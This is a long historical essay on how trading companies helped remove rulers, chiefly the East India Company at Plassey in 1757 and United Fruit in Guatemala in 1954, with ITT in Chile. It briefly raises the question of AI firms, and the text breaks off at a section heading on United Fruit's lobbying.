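# Companies that helped remove national leaders, from Plassey to Guatemala and Chile, and what they suggest about AI firms

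## What does it mean for a company to remove a ruler?

In a corporate-backed removal, a company contributes to a ruler's fall by persuading a government to act, paying people, helping to plan it or supplying force. The three best-known cases come from Bengal, Guatemala and Chile, and historians still argue about how much the company mattered in each.

In 1757 Siraj-ud-Daulah was the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal, India's richest province. On 23 June, near the village of Plassey, about 3,000 troops under Robert Clive of the English East India Company routed his army of around 50,000, according to the National Army Museum's *Battle of Plassey*. Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, had already joined a plot against him. He kept his cavalry out of the fight and then took the throne.

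President Jacobo Árbenz of Guatemala lost power in June 1954, after the US Central Intelligence Agency launched an operation against him. The operation began on 18 June, according to ADST, an oral-history archive of American diplomacy. Árbenz's land reform had affected the United Fruit Company, an American banana grower, which protested that $600,000 was too little compensation, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2004).

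In Chile, the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973. Allende had meant to bring the Chilean telephone company under Chilean ownership. Its owner was an American firm, International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT). The Church Committee's *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975), a United States Senate staff report, reports that ITT passed at least $350,000 to the campaign of Allende's conservative rival in the 1970 election. That was an attempt to keep a politician out of office, which is a different act from overthrowing a president, and it came three years before the coup.

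Could one of the firms now developing the most capable artificial intelligence also help bring down a government? The earlier cases can help answer this question only once it is clear what the companies did.

### What a company can contribute

"The company removed the ruler" can describe different kinds of involvement. The East India Company sent soldiers, while ITT backed a candidate who lost. These kinds of involvement fall into five roles, and a company can play several of them in one case.

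- Persuading: the company presses its home government (the government of the country where it has its seat or its charter) to act against the ruler. In 1970 an ITT board member who had once run the CIA telephoned the agency's current director, and a meeting with ITT's chairman followed.
- Paying insiders: the company gives money to officers, officials, financiers or politicians of the ruler's own country. ITT's $350,000 for Allende's rival, Jorge Alessandri, is an example.
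- Helping to plan: the company's people work on the choice of successor, the terms or the timing. William Watts, a Company agent in Bengal, negotiated the secret agreement with Mir Jafar.
- Supplying force: the company provides soldiers, ships, aircraft or weapons, as the East India Company did at Plassey.
- Only profiting: the company gains from a removal that it did nothing to bring about. United Fruit would belong here if the people who call its influence irrelevant are right.

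A removal does not count as corporate-backed just because a company profited from it. Cases where a company only profited still need a name, because suspicion often starts with who stood to gain. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and his brother Allen, who headed the CIA, both owned United Fruit stock, and The Foreign Service Journal notes that some people have attributed American policy in Guatemala to those holdings. Shareholdings are a good reason to look for evidence that a company persuaded officials, but they do not show that it did.

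When a company and its government are in contact, the government is sometimes the one doing the persuading. After Allende came first in the vote of September 1970, a CIA official tried to persuade ITT to join a campaign of economic pressure on Chile. ITT listened but, according to the CIA's own records, did little about it. Earlier that summer, the agency had refused ITT's offer of $1 million for Alessandri's campaign, but its officers told the company which go-between it could trust with the money. A single word like "involved" is too vague to describe the CIA's role, since the agency declined to handle the money but still helped with the plan.

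### A company with an army and a company without one

What removing a ruler involves depends largely on whether the company has its own soldiers. The East India Company lawfully had its own. It was a chartered company, to which the English Crown had granted a monopoly on a branch of trade and powers that today belong to states. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, call such bodies "company-states". They could wage war, conduct diplomacy with non-European powers, collect taxes, mint money and run courts, and their investors still expected a profit. According to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), the East India Company could raise its own forces, choose their commanders and make peace with non-Christian rulers from 1661.

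Rulers handed out these powers because they could not do the work themselves. Early modern treasuries had little to spend on distant expansion, and the voyage between Europe and Asia took about five months each way. The distance also weakened the directors' control over their own officers. According to a book extract on the blog Far Outliers (2020), the Company's officers in Bengal had strict instructions to repel French attacks and otherwise avoid ruinous wars with their Mughal hosts. The officers ignored those instructions, partly for their own gain, and then described the coup to London in terms they knew the directors would like. They adopted the plot as policy in April 1757 and fought the battle in June, when getting an answer from London would have taken about ten months.

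The people who wanted the nawab gone were Company employees with private trading interests of their own, and their board was on the other side of the world, so it is too simple to say that "the Company wanted" him removed. About a fifth of Clive's force, some 600 men, were Crown troops from the 39th Regiment rather than the Company's own. The Company's army became much larger later, once it had Bengal's revenues. In a 1769 speech that ProMarket quotes, Clive told Parliament that the Company had fifty thousand men.

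Phillips and Sharman give two reasons for the decline of company-states. Conquest left the companies with armies and administrations that cost more than the new territories brought in, and European governments became able to rule distant places without them. Late in the nineteenth century, when military force had become the work of states and companies mainly did business, several governments tried to revive the model in Africa, Southeast Asia and the South Pacific. The new companies either folded within a few years or kept operating at a loss.

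United Fruit and ITT belong to that later world. A modern multinational does business in many countries but has no charter to make war in any of them. To bring down the ruler of a host government (the government of a country where it operates), it generally has to borrow force from its home government or from the host country's own officers, and either can refuse. In 1970 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, rejected a million dollars from ITT. He explained in a memoir, quoted in EBSCO's *ITT Actions Cause Suspicion of Involvement in a Chilean Coup*, that covert action (an operation in which a government hides its own part) was "not a field for private enterprise" in Chile. Kissinger objected to the company acting, but allowed that he may have agreed with its aim.

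Open's *The First Predator* describes today's largest corporations, including Google, as "tame beasts" next to the East India Company. That seems right as far as armies go, but companies have never needed a charter to persuade officials and pay politicians, as ITT did.

### How a ruler's fall goes into the record

Political scientists study how leaders lose power using datasets that have no category for removal by a company. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a widely used dataset that covers the effective leaders of independent states from 1875 onwards. Apart from natural death in office, it has three categories of exit.

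In a regular exit, the leader leaves under the country's own rules and conventions, by retiring, reaching a term limit or losing an election. An irregular exit breaks those rules, usually through a coup, a revolt or an assassination. In a foreign removal, another state directly removes the leader, for instance by a successful invasion. Allende's fall counts as irregular because Chilean forces carried out the coup. Under the dataset's rules, it would count as irregular even if Washington had arranged the entire coup.

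A company could therefore persuade, pay and plan, and as long as local soldiers removed the leader, the dataset would list the removal as an irregular exit like any other. Money for elections would be even harder to see. If ITT had spent its $350,000 to defeat a sitting president, and the president had lost the vote and left office, that would count as a regular exit, the same category as an ordinary retirement. Plassey is too early for the dataset, and would fit it awkwardly anyway because the foreign army there belonged mostly to a company.

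### Four questions to ask of each case

The record does not settle what a company did, so we have to ask the same four questions about each case: who wanted the ruler removed, who paid for it, who used force, and whether it would have happened without the company.

Usually several parties wanted the ruler removed. In Bengal, the Jagat Seths, a family of bankers, feared that the nawab would seize their wealth; Mir Jafar wanted the throne; and the Company was alarmed that the nawab was negotiating with the French. People's stated motives deserve some suspicion, particularly when they have an audience in mind. In a telegram quoted in the College of Wooster's *Contextual Essay*, the American ambassador in Guatemala advised Washington to "play down fruit company problem" and concentrate on communism. That advice could equally have come from someone hiding the real motive or from someone who thought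 the fruit company was a distraction from it.

The money is easier to trace, though it did not always come from the company. At Plassey the insider, Mir Jafar, promised the company £500,000, according to The Past's *A victory of significance*. In Guatemala, American officials bribed the military rivals of Carlos Castillo Armas, the colonel who replaced Árbenz, according to History Cooperative. The index to the official documents published by the Office of the Historian lists a budget for the CIA operation and a programme to win over Guatemalan soldiers. In Chile, ITT and other American companies together passed around $700,000 to Alessandri's side before the 1970 election, and the CIA spent $8 million between that election and the coup.

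It is clear who used force in Bengal and in Chile, where the country's own military acted. For Guatemala, two accounts contradict each other. According to an article from the reference publisher EBSCO, aircraft belonging to United Fruit took part in raids before the invasion, but The Foreign Service Journal finds no proof that the company had any role in organising or executing the coup.

The last of the four questions is by far the hardest, because we can't observe what would have happened in 1757 without the East India Company. According to Dawn's *A new look at the Plassey conspiracy*, the historians Peter Marshall and Rajat Kanta Ray trace the plot to disaffected nobles and bankers at the nawab's court. *Palashi, The Battle of*, by K. M. Mohsin and Sushil Chaudhury in Banglapedia, argues instead that Company agents sought out the malcontents, and that without the British there would probably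 have been no coup. But who started the plot doesn't settle whether the Company was necessary. Even if the bankers started it, they needed an army, and the Company had one to offer. Clive also needed the courtiers. According to Chaudhury's *The Road to Plassey* in The Daily Star, Clive wrote four days before the battle that he would not cross the river unless Mir Jafar joined him, although he was also considering other allies.

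It is even less certain that United Fruit caused the coup in Guatemala. *Bitter Fruit*, by Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer, gave the company a decisive role in encouraging the American government to act. José Manuel Fortuny, who had led Guatemala's communists, thought the United States would have overthrown them "even if we had grown no bananas". John Foster Dulles said much the same a few weeks before the coup, but he had good reason to play down the company's influence. Fortuny had no reason to protect an American fruit company, so his opinion is worth more, though he was still guessing what other people would have done.

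ITT's money failed to win the 1970 election for its candidate, who got 34.9 per cent of the vote to Allende's 36.3. ITT also gave money to people associated with *El Mercurio*, a Santiago newspaper that the CIA supported too. In a later memorandum, the CIA credited the paper, along with other media it backed, with helping to set the stage for the 1973 coup. The memorandum's conclusion does not establish how much ITT's money contributed to that.

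Set against the three cases, the five roles come out as follows, with "disputed" wherever accounts conflict.

| Role | East India Company, Bengal, 1757 | United Fruit, Guatemala, 1954 | ITT, Chile, 1970–73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded its home government | None shown; its officers acted without waiting for London | Disputed: decisive for Schlesinger and Kinzer, irrelevant for Fortuny | Tried in 1970; the CIA was already working against Allende |
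| Paid insiders | Yes, with bribes at court; Mir Jafar also promised to pay the Company | None shown; American officials bribed officers | Yes: at least $350,000 for Allende's rival in 1970 |
| Helped to plan | Yes; disputed whether it began the plot | No proof, according to The Foreign Service Journal | In 1970, with the CIA, on how to pass the money; none shown for the 1973 coup |
| Supplied force | Yes, alongside Crown troops | Disputed: company aircraft according to EBSCO, no proof according to The Foreign Service Journal | None shown |
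| Only profited | No | Disputed | No |

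## How did the East India Company replace the ruler of Bengal in 1757?

Siraj-ud-Daulah became nawab in April 1756, in his early twenties, when his grandfather Alivardi Khan died. Ten weeks later he captured Calcutta, the East India Company's main settlement in Bengal, and about a year after that he was dead. Much of the evidence for what happened in between comes from the men who overthrew him. *The Battle of Plassey*, a letter Clive sent to the Company on 26 July 1757 to report his triumph, describes the plot and the fighting a month after the event. Some fifteen years later, Clive was defending his fortune when he and several colleagues answered questions from a committee of MPs. Their evidence appeared in 1773 in the House of Commons' *Report from the Select Committee*.

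### The quarrel and the loss of Calcutta

The Company's directors expected war with France and had told Calcutta to put its defences in order. Drake, the governor, repaired the line of guns facing the river and added a redoubt without asking the nawab, who ordered him to stop and to pull down what he had built. Around the same time, the settlement let in Krishna Das ("Kissindas" in the English records), a former official from Dacca who arrived by boat with his family and, people supposed, much treasure. The nawab sent a messenger to demand him back, but the messenger came in disguise and Drake had him turned out of the town.

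The other grievance was the Company's imperial grant, which gave it trading exemptions that other merchants did not have. In early June 1756 the nawab's troops took the Company's trading post at Kasimbazar, near his capital Murshidabad, and made its chief, William Watts, sign a bond. John Cooke, the Calcutta council's secretary, later told the House of Commons that the bond obliged the Company to trade on the same terms as everyone else.

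The nawab, a new ruler, seems to have wanted a foreign trading company to obey him more than he wanted its money. When the Company's council asked a well-connected merchant to find out whether a payment would settle the dispute, he answered that the nawab was not after payment. Company men tended to say afterwards that the nawab simply wanted plunder. Richard Becher, who had run the Dacca post, thought the nawab would have marched on Calcutta whatever the English did, but he also conceded that merchants living under the nawab's protection had no business sheltering one of his subjects.

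Calcutta could barely defend itself. Cooke counted no more than 170 men fit for duty in the garrison before the council called out the militia. The attack began on 16 June. On the 19th Drake and several senior officers escaped to the ships, and those left behind surrendered the next day. That night the nawab's guards shut the prisoners in the garrison's own lock-up, a room about 18 feet by 14 later known as the Black Hole. Cooke, who was inside, remembered nearly 150 people going in and 22 coming out alive. He did not believe that the nawab had intended a massacre or known how small the room was. Even so, the story served as a justification for revenge and conquest, according to the National Army Museum.

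### What the Crown supplied

The Company's council at Madras, on India's south-east coast, organised the rescue but relied on Royal Navy ships commanded by Admiral Charles Watson. In an August 1756 letter, printed in the document collection *Bengal in 1756-57*, Watson advised waiting until late September because he expected a third of the men to fall sick if they sailed during the rains. The expedition left in mid-October. Clive put its strength at about 700 of the Company's European soldiers and 1,200 sepoys (Indian infantry), plus 250 men of the Crown's 39th Regiment, who served on board as marines.

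Clive and Watson retook Calcutta on 2 January 1757 after a few shots, then quarrelled over who had taken it. Clive entered the fort at the head of the Company's troops and met a Crown officer, Captain Eyre Coote, who had a paper from Watson appointing him governor of the fort. Clive threatened to arrest him. Watson sent word that if Clive did not leave, the ships would drive him out with gunfire. According to Clive's evidence to the House of Commons, Watson then came ashore, accepted the keys and handed them to the Company's governor. The episode shows that "the British" were not a single actor. Clive himself held both a King's commission as lieutenant colonel and an appointment from the Madras council as the Company's commander. The Madras council had also made him independent of the Calcutta council, because it feared Calcutta would refuse to send the troops back.

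The nawab returned with his army in February. Clive attacked his camp at dawn with the help of several hundred sailors, but lost his way in thick fog and came out on the other side of the camp. About 150 of his men were killed or wounded. World History Encyclopedia calls this a setback that forced Clive to retreat. The nawab nevertheless made peace within days. Under the Treaty of Alinagar, dated 9 February 1757, the Company regained its old trading privileges.

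News had just arrived that Britain and France were at war. The French, who had a fortified settlement at Chandernagore, a little upriver from Calcutta, offered to stay neutral in Bengal. The nawab forbade the English to attack them and said he would treat an attack as an act against himself. The Company's Select Committee, the small group that ran political and military business in Calcutta, had to decide whether to attack anyway. Clive wanted to, while Becher and, at first, Major Kilpatrick preferred neutrality. Drake's opinion was so unclear that his colleagues recorded it as "no opinion at all". Kilpatrick then asked Clive whether they could beat the French and the nawab together, and when Clive said they could, he changed sides, making the vote two to one for attacking. The squadron came up the river, and Chandernagore surrendered in March. Clive admitted that the ships were chiefly responsible.

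Sir George Pocock, Watson's second in command, told the House of Commons that the change of ruler could not have happened without the King's ships. Clive thought that if the soldiers had somehow reached Calcutta, the rest would have followed without the fleet. Each man was defending his own service, but Clive's condition was a large concession, because the soldiers reached Calcutta by sea in a naval convoy.

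Company officers in Bengal, not the British government, decided to depose the ruler, though the Crown supplied much of the force. One of Watson's lieutenants, Captain Brereton, remembered the admiral calling it an "extraordinary" measure to overthrow a man with whom they had so recently signed a treaty. But Watson lent the navy's help because he had general orders from the King to assist the Company in its affairs.

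### The secret agreement and the false one

With the French gone, the nawab had few allies. The Jagat Seth bankers, headed by Mahtab Rai, already feared for their wealth, and according to the National Army Museum, they and Clive jointly offered the throne to Mir Jafar. World History Encyclopedia gives the bankers a slightly different but compatible motive, which was that they worried a wider conflict would ruin trade with Europeans. The Seths were a powerful family for the nawab to lose. Clive later wrote that Murshidabad was as large and rich as London, and that some of its citizens were far wealthier than anyone in London.

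Mir Jafar was the army's paymaster and had married into Alivardi Khan's family. Watts handled the negotiations from Murshidabad and wrote to Clive in cipher. The two sides reached a final agreement only in the second week of June. In return for the throne, according to EBSCO, Mir Jafar would confirm the privileges granted at Alinagar, ally himself with the Company, shut the French out of Bengal and pay for the losses at Calcutta. The army and the navy would also receive gifts. Becher then suggested that the committee members, who had set "the whole machine in motion", deserved something too, and someone wrote to Watts to say so. The letter does not appear in the Company's official proceedings. Becher said this was because the committee had not considered it public business.

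One of the go-betweens was Amir Chand, whom the English called Omichund, a Calcutta merchant who knew the court well and worked as Watts's agent there. He demanded five per cent of the nawab's treasure and a further 30 lakh rupees (a lakh is 100,000), or 20 lakh as Becher remembered it. He threatened to tell the nawab everything if he did not get it, in which case Watts would probably die. Clive drew up a real treaty that left Amir Chand out and a false one, on red paper, that promised him the money and that Watts could show him.

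Watson would not sign the red treaty, but it carried his name anyway. Clive told the House of Commons that he had ordered a man named Lushington to sign for the admiral and that, as far as he remembered, Watson had given permission. Brereton swore that Watson had refused to let anyone sign for him and thought the scheme dishonourable. Cooke remembered Watson shrugging and leaving them to do as they pleased. Watson had died in August 1757 and could not give his own account. Clive said that he would do it again "a hundred times". Amir Chand learned of the deception after the battle, when he asked for his red treaty.

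### Plassey

By early June people in Murshidabad were talking openly about the plot. The nawab dismissed Mir Jafar from his post around 9 June, and some of his advisers urged him to strike at once. Instead he reconciled with Mir Jafar, and they swore oaths to each other on the Koran. Jean Law, who ran the French post at Kasimbazar, thought that any other ruler would have locked up Mir Jafar and the Seths, and that the English would then probably not have dared to advance. Law guessed that the nawab held back because he no longer knew whom he could trust. Sushil Chaudhury quotes both remarks in The Daily Star.

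Clive marched on 13 June. Mir Jafar had promised to meet him with a large force at Katwa, some way short of Plassey, but Clive found only letters there. In them, Mir Jafar explained that the nawab had made him swear not to act against him, and that he would do his part once the armies met. Other letters warned Amir Chand that Mir Jafar and the nawab were now on the same side. Clive called a council of war. In his account, all the main officers except Coote and a Captain Grant opposed attacking before they knew more. Clive considered the decision for about a day by his own account, or about an hour according to World History Encyclopedia, then ordered the army across the river. He later told MPs that following the council's advice would have ruined the Company.

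Clive counted about 3,000 men in his army, including about 1,000 Europeans, and eight cannon. He estimated that the nawab had 50,000 men, 15,000 of them cavalry, and more than forty guns. The National Army Museum's figure of 600 men from the 39th Regiment looks too high. Clive and World History Encyclopedia both put the number at about 250, and Pocock reported about 300 Crown troops. Pocock also mentioned 50 seamen and a few naval officers, who helped work the guns. By these counts, the Crown's men made up closer to a tenth of Clive's army than a fifth.

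The fighting on 23 June was mostly an exchange of artillery. Clive's men sheltered behind the mud banks of a mango grove and planned to attack the nawab's camp after dark. Around noon it rained heavily. The English gunners had covered their powder but the nawab's had not, and when his troops advanced, expecting the English cannon to be silent, they came under fire. By the afternoon several of the nawab's senior officers were dead and his army was wavering. The English stormed a corner of the camp and the rest of his army ran. Clive reported 22 killed and 50 wounded on his own side, most of them Indian soldiers, and guessed that 500 had died on the other.

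Mir Jafar helped the English by keeping his troops out of the fighting. This was valuable because they were positioned where they could have outflanked the English. Clive described a large body of troops "hovering on our right" that gave no signal. His men fired at it several times to keep it away, but the troops turned out to be their allies. Mir Jafar sent congratulations after the battle and came to see Clive the next day.

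Siraj-ud-Daulah escaped on a camel to Murshidabad, sent off what jewels he could and fled the following night with two or three attendants. In Clive's version, he took shelter with a fakir, a religious ascetic, whose nose and ears he had once ordered cut off. The fakir informed Mir Jafar's brother, and Mir Jafar's son Miran had the captive put to death in the city, supposedly without his father's knowledge. Clive said he heard about it the next day, when Mir Jafar apologised and said the prisoner had been stirring up mutiny. This account is convenient for both Clive and Mir Jafar, and the National Army Museum says Mir Jafar killed him. In both accounts, insiders killed Siraj-ud-Daulah after a Company army had defeated him.

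News took so long to reach London that on 3 March 1758 the directors were still advising their officers to seek compensation from Siraj-ud-Daulah, who had been dead for eight months. Five days later they wrote again to thank Clive for an "extraordinary and unexpected revolution", and appointed him governor.

### Who was paid, and how much

In *The Anarchy*, excerpted by Scroll.in, William Dalrymple puts Mir Jafar's payments to "the Company and its servants" at around £1,238,575, including at least £170,000 for Clive. Witnesses before the House of Commons gave the amounts of many individual payments, mostly in rupees, so readers can check his figures against their testimony.

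| Recipient | Amount according to the witnesses |
|---|---|
| The Company | £1.2 million |
| European residents of Calcutta, for their losses | £600,000 |
| Army and navy | £600,000 (50 lakh rupees) |
| Drake and Clive, as committee members | 2.8 lakh each |
| Watts, Kilpatrick and Becher, as committee members | 2.4 lakh each |
| Six or seven other councillors | 1 lakh each |
| Clive, private present | about 16 lakh |
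| Watts, private present | about 8 lakh |
| Walsh, private present | about 5 lakh |
| Four others, private presents | about 7 lakh together |

Dalrymple's total of £1.24 million very probably leaves out the Company's compensation, which alone nearly equals that figure. The total matches the money for individuals. The shares of the committee and council and the private presents came to about 55 lakh rupees, worth £620,000 to £660,000 depending on the exchange rate. Adding the £600,000 for the army and navy gives £1.22 to £1.26 million. With the Company's compensation included, Mir Jafar's full bill was more than £3 million. Clive believed that the old nawab's treasury held three or four million.

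Clive himself received a private present of 16 lakh, 2.8 lakh as a committee member and about 2 lakh as commander of the army, or 20.8 lakh altogether. EBSCO gives his lump sum as £234,000, which matches 20.8 lakh at just under nine rupees to the pound. The figure of "at least £170,000" seems to cover only the private present. Mir Jafar also gave him a lifetime income of about £30,000 a year from lands near Calcutta.

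None of this broke the Company's rules at the time. Clive told a House of Commons committee that taking a present was honourable if an independent prince gave it freely, and dishonourable if the prince was a dependant. He counted Mir Jafar as independent. But Mir Jafar was not very independent, since he owed his throne to the Company's army and owed money to Clive, its commander. In an open letter to the Company's shareholders, which he read to the same committee, Clive himself described the treaty payments as conditional on the English keeping Mir Jafar in power.

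The Company received compensation for the sacking of Calcutta and gained a friendlier nawab, while about a dozen of its officers personally received more money than they could have hoped to make in a lifetime of trade.

### Did Bengal's elite bring the Company in?

*A Historian and his Times*, Marshall's (2019) obituary essay on his friend Sushil Chaudhury, traces the historians' disagreement over who started the conspiracy to a turn in British scholarship towards "Indian agency". C. A. Bayly, for instance, wrote of a crisis in eighteenth-century India that drew Indian money and expertise into partnership with the invader. On this view, the Company entered an existing quarrel among Bengalis. Many South Asian historians saw this as a defence of empire. Chaudhury, who blamed the British for the plot, denied that Bengal was in any crisis before Plassey. Marshall's account is fair, though he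 is on the other side of the argument from Chaudhury.

The best evidence for the first view is Clive's letter to the Company in July 1757. He wrote that some of the nawab's principal officers "made overtures to us for dethroning him". If he gave the order of events correctly, the officers made the first approach.

Clive gave the MPs a different account. He said that after the decision to attack Chandernagore, he had repeatedly warned the committee that they could not stop there, because they had established themselves by force and the nawab would use force to drive them out. He had then suggested "the necessity of a revolution" to Watson, Pocock and the committee, and they had agreed. He mentioned the discontent in the nawab's army, which he called "a favourable opportunity", and the choice of Mir Jafar only after describing this agreement. Becher thought the idea of making Mir Jafar nawab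 dated from about May.

I lean towards the account Clive later gave Parliament over the one he sent the Company's directors in 1757. The directors had not authorised a coup, so it suited him to credit the nawab's officers with the idea. Before Parliament he had less reason to hide his initiative, and some reason to exaggerate it, because by then he had a peerage and a reputation as a conqueror to protect. But the later account was also damaging, because in it he admitted planning to overthrow a ruler with whom the Company was at peace. I find it more credible for that reason, and because it fits what the committee did in March, when it attacked Chandernagore knowing that this might mean war with the nawab.

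Chaudhury's own evidence, in The Daily Star, comes mostly from June, after the agreement with Mir Jafar. On 11 June the Select Committee resolved to march at once, before the plot could leak and leave the English to face the nawab alone. Watts expected the conspirators at court to "stand neutral" and wait to see who won. At Katwa, Clive was considering other allies, including the Marathas and the vizier in Delhi. This is good evidence that the English pushed the plan through, but it cannot show who first thought of it.

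The court had also changed its own rulers before. Alivardi Khan was a general who had taken power after the death of an earlier nawab, according to Dawn's review of Chaudhury's book on Murshidabad. Discontented nobles and bankers did not need a foreign company to suggest replacing the nawab. But they seem to have misjudged the Company. Having recently seen it humiliated at Calcutta, they took it for a small trading business that depended on their favour, and did not take into account the navy behind it.

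Sudeep Chakravarti contrasts a colonial story about a nawab nobody could stand with a nationalist one about a betrayed hero. Live History India's *Plassey*, a review of his book, places the truth somewhere between them. The evidence slightly favours Chaudhury on who began the plot, since Clive and the committee had probably decided to remove the nawab before they chose a replacement. But they had not created the discontent at court, and without it they would have faced 50,000 men who were all willing to fight.

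### One removal leads to the next

Mir Jafar had promised more than he could pay. He mortgaged lands yielding £700,000 a year to cover what he still owed, and his soldiers went without wages. Within three months Clive was back in Murshidabad trying to restore order. According to Scroll.in, by the end of 1758 Clive was calling Mir Jafar an "old fool" and telling the chairman of the directors that 2,000 European soldiers could conquer the whole country.

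Clive sailed for England in early 1760, and later that year the Calcutta council replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim. A second parliamentary report from 1773, the House of Commons' *Report from the Committee*, collected evidence on what followed. General John Carnac, who had served in Bengal, said that only a few council members had pushed the change through, using a temporary majority. Mir Qasim offered 20 lakh rupees, which the new governor, Henry Vansittart, said he had refused until the Company was paid what it was owed. Another member of the Select Committee, William McGuire, admitted to receiving 1.8 lakh.

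The English had promoted Mir Qasim, but as Carnac put it, he had no assurance that they would keep faith with him any better than they had with Mir Jafar. So he moved his capital further from Calcutta, dismissed troops he suspected of liking the English, and began to manufacture arms and drill an army on European lines. Carnac took these steps as proof that Mir Qasim meant to fight, but they could equally have been precautions by a ruler who had seen the Company depose his predecessor.

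Trade was also in dispute. After Plassey, Company employees had begun trading salt, betel nut and tobacco for themselves, usually without paying the nawab's duties. Stanlake Batson, a former councillor, told the House of Commons that the duties were only a pretext for the war. But he also confirmed that the English generally traded duty free and that he had paid no duty on his own first cargo of salt. Carnac conceded that there had probably been "some abuses".

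War began in July 1763, after Mir Qasim's men killed a Company envoy, Peter Amyatt, and his party. The council put Mir Jafar back on the throne he had lost three years earlier. It had so little cash that the army began the campaign with less than 10,000 rupees in the treasury. About 420 of the army's roughly 650 European soldiers were King's troops, a far larger share than at Plassey. Mir Qasim lost battle after battle, and as he retreated he had some 200 English prisoners killed. He treated the Seths, the bankers who had helped to choose Mir Jafar as nawab in 1757, as traitors and killed two of them. The advancing army found their bodies in a house in Bihar.

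Mir Qasim escaped to the neighbouring state of Awadh and joined forces with its ruler and the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam. The Company's army beat all three at Buxar in October 1764. When Mir Jafar died the following January, the council had to approve a successor, and it chose his son Najm-ud-Daula, aged about twenty, over a six-year-old grandson. The new nawab had to accept a minister of the council's choosing, leave the defence of Bengal to the Company and pay it five lakh rupees a month. He also gave Governor Spencer a present of two lakh, and most of the councillors one lakh or more each. The Seths' banking house gave several of the negotiators 10,000 rupees each, hoping they would recommend it to the nawab. Harry Verelst, a councillor who was away at the time, thought the grandson would have been the shrewder choice, because a child that young would not have wanted power for himself.

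By then the Company was spending about £1.1 million a year on its forces in Bengal, out of an income of about £1.4 million. In 1761 it had turned down the *diwani*, the right to collect the province's taxes. The directors had approved of the refusal because it fit their repeated instructions to officers not to take on territory. Clive returned as governor in May 1765 and accepted the *diwani* from Shah Alam later that year. The Company now collected the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, and used it to buy the goods it shipped to Britain.

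## What part did United Fruit play in the fall of Árbenz in 1954?

Guatemala could hardly trade without United Fruit, though the company, unlike the East India Company, had no army. It employed up to 40,000 people on two huge banana estates, Tiquisate and Bananera, according to Cullather's *Secret History* (1999), a CIA staff historian's account of the 1954 operation, written from the agency's files and later released with cuts. Jorge Ubico, the dictator who ruled from 1931 to 1944, had given the company its land and let it operate there as it pleased. In return, it invested heavily and bought control of the railway. By March 1952 its ships carried nearly all of Guatemala's overseas trade and only the government employed more people, according to an intelligence estimate in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952-1954. Guatemala* (2003), a volume of declassified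 documents. *Secret History* also lists the electric utility among the company's holdings, but a May 1953 memorandum, which the College of Wooster excerpts, names a different American owner.

Guatemalans called the company *El Pulpo*, the Octopus. According to the intelligence estimate, it offered better wages and benefits than anyone else in the country, but nationalists still resented it. One reason was the railway's prices. In Fisher's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1953), Guillermo Toriello, Guatemala's ambassador in Washington, complained that United Fruit paid $75 to move a railway car of bananas while Guatemalans paid $575 per car. His government was building a highway to the Atlantic to compete with the railway.

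United Fruit's quarrel with the Guatemalan government began before Árbenz took office. In 1947 his predecessor, Juan José Arévalo, signed a labour code that gave industrial workers the right to organise and counted any estate with 500 or more workers as an industry. The code also covered many large Guatemalan farms, but United Fruit called it discrimination, and the American embassy agreed. An embassy official said that the treatment of Guatemalan companies was none of Washington's business, "but if they handle an American company roughly it is our business".

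In September 1951, six months after Árbenz took office, a storm flattened part of United Fruit's plantation at Tiquisate. The company suspended some 4,000 of the 7,000 workers there without pay, and a court ordered it to take them back. Walter Turnbull, a company vice-president, ignored the order and told Árbenz that United Fruit would halt its operations in Guatemala unless the government guaranteed three years without wage increases and exempted the company from the labour code.

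### Decree 900 and the price of idle land

About 2 per cent of the population controlled more than 72 per cent of Guatemala's arable land, and less than 12 per cent of privately owned land was under cultivation. Decree 900, the land reform law of 17 June 1952, allowed the state to take idle land over 223 acres and distribute it in plots of 8 to 33 acres. Fully used farms of any size were exempt, as were farms of up to 670 acres, according to UMBC's *Topic Background*, a university teaching guide. Peasants who received plots would pay the government 3 to 5 per cent of the assessed value each year. Former owners would be compensated for the value they had declared to the tax office, in 25-year bonds at 3 per cent interest.

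American aid officials thought Árbenz's land reform law moderate and compared it with reforms that the United States was sponsoring in Japan and Taiwan. Cullather points out that the CIA was paying for programmes elsewhere that helped peasants buy small farms. It objected to this law because Árbenz had asked three members of the PGT, Guatemala's communist party, to draft it, among them his friend and speechwriter José Manuel Fortuny. The party never had more than 4,000 members and held four of the 61 seats in congress, but the agency expected thousands of new smallholders to feel that they owed the party their land.

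Land invasions and attacks on landholders were common while the government carried out the law, as Gedda wrote in *50 Years Ago in Guatemala* (2004). When the supreme court declared the law unconstitutional in February 1953, Árbenz dismissed the justices.

That month the government moved against Tiquisate. It planned to take 225,000 of the estate's 300,000 acres and leave the company its banana groves, pastures and buildings, according to Time's *Guatemala Expropriation*. More than half of the land was woods and brush. But the company had leased 87,000 acres to others for cattle and crops and lent 12,000 to its workers for corn and beans, so other people were using a good part of the "idle" land. The company wanted the reserve because Panama disease, a fungal infection, eventually spread through its banana land and forced it to plant elsewhere. It also held empty land partly to keep it from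 competitors, according to UMBC.

Time later reported final figures of 233,973 acres taken, $594,572 in bonds offered (about $2.50 an acre) and $15,854,849 demanded (about $68 an acre). Cullather gives a tax value of just over $1 million and a company claim of nearly $20 million. His footnotes use almost the same two figures for all of the company's Tiquisate land, which may explain the difference.

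Toriello defended the offer partly from experience, because the state had expropriated land from him too and he thought the declared tax value was a just payment. He added that United Fruit could rent nationalised land if it needed more. Washington instead relied on a rule it had set after Mexico seized American oil companies in 1938, which required compensation to be "adequate, effective and prompt".

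*Time* traced that phrase to Cordell Hull, secretary of state during the Mexican seizures. In his memoir, *Mandate for Change*, Eisenhower called the offer "woefully inadequate" but conceded that expropriation does not prove communism, since Mexico's had nothing to do with communists.

United Fruit had a weak case against the valuation, because it had supplied the figure itself to keep its taxes down. Its objection to being paid in bonds was stronger, because nobody could sell them and they were therefore worth less than their face value. An appeal to the supreme court was unlikely to help after the justices had been dismissed. On 20 April 1954 the State Department presented the full claim on the company's behalf. Guatemala rejected it on 24 May and denied that the matter was open to international discussion.

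### The lobbyist and the publicist

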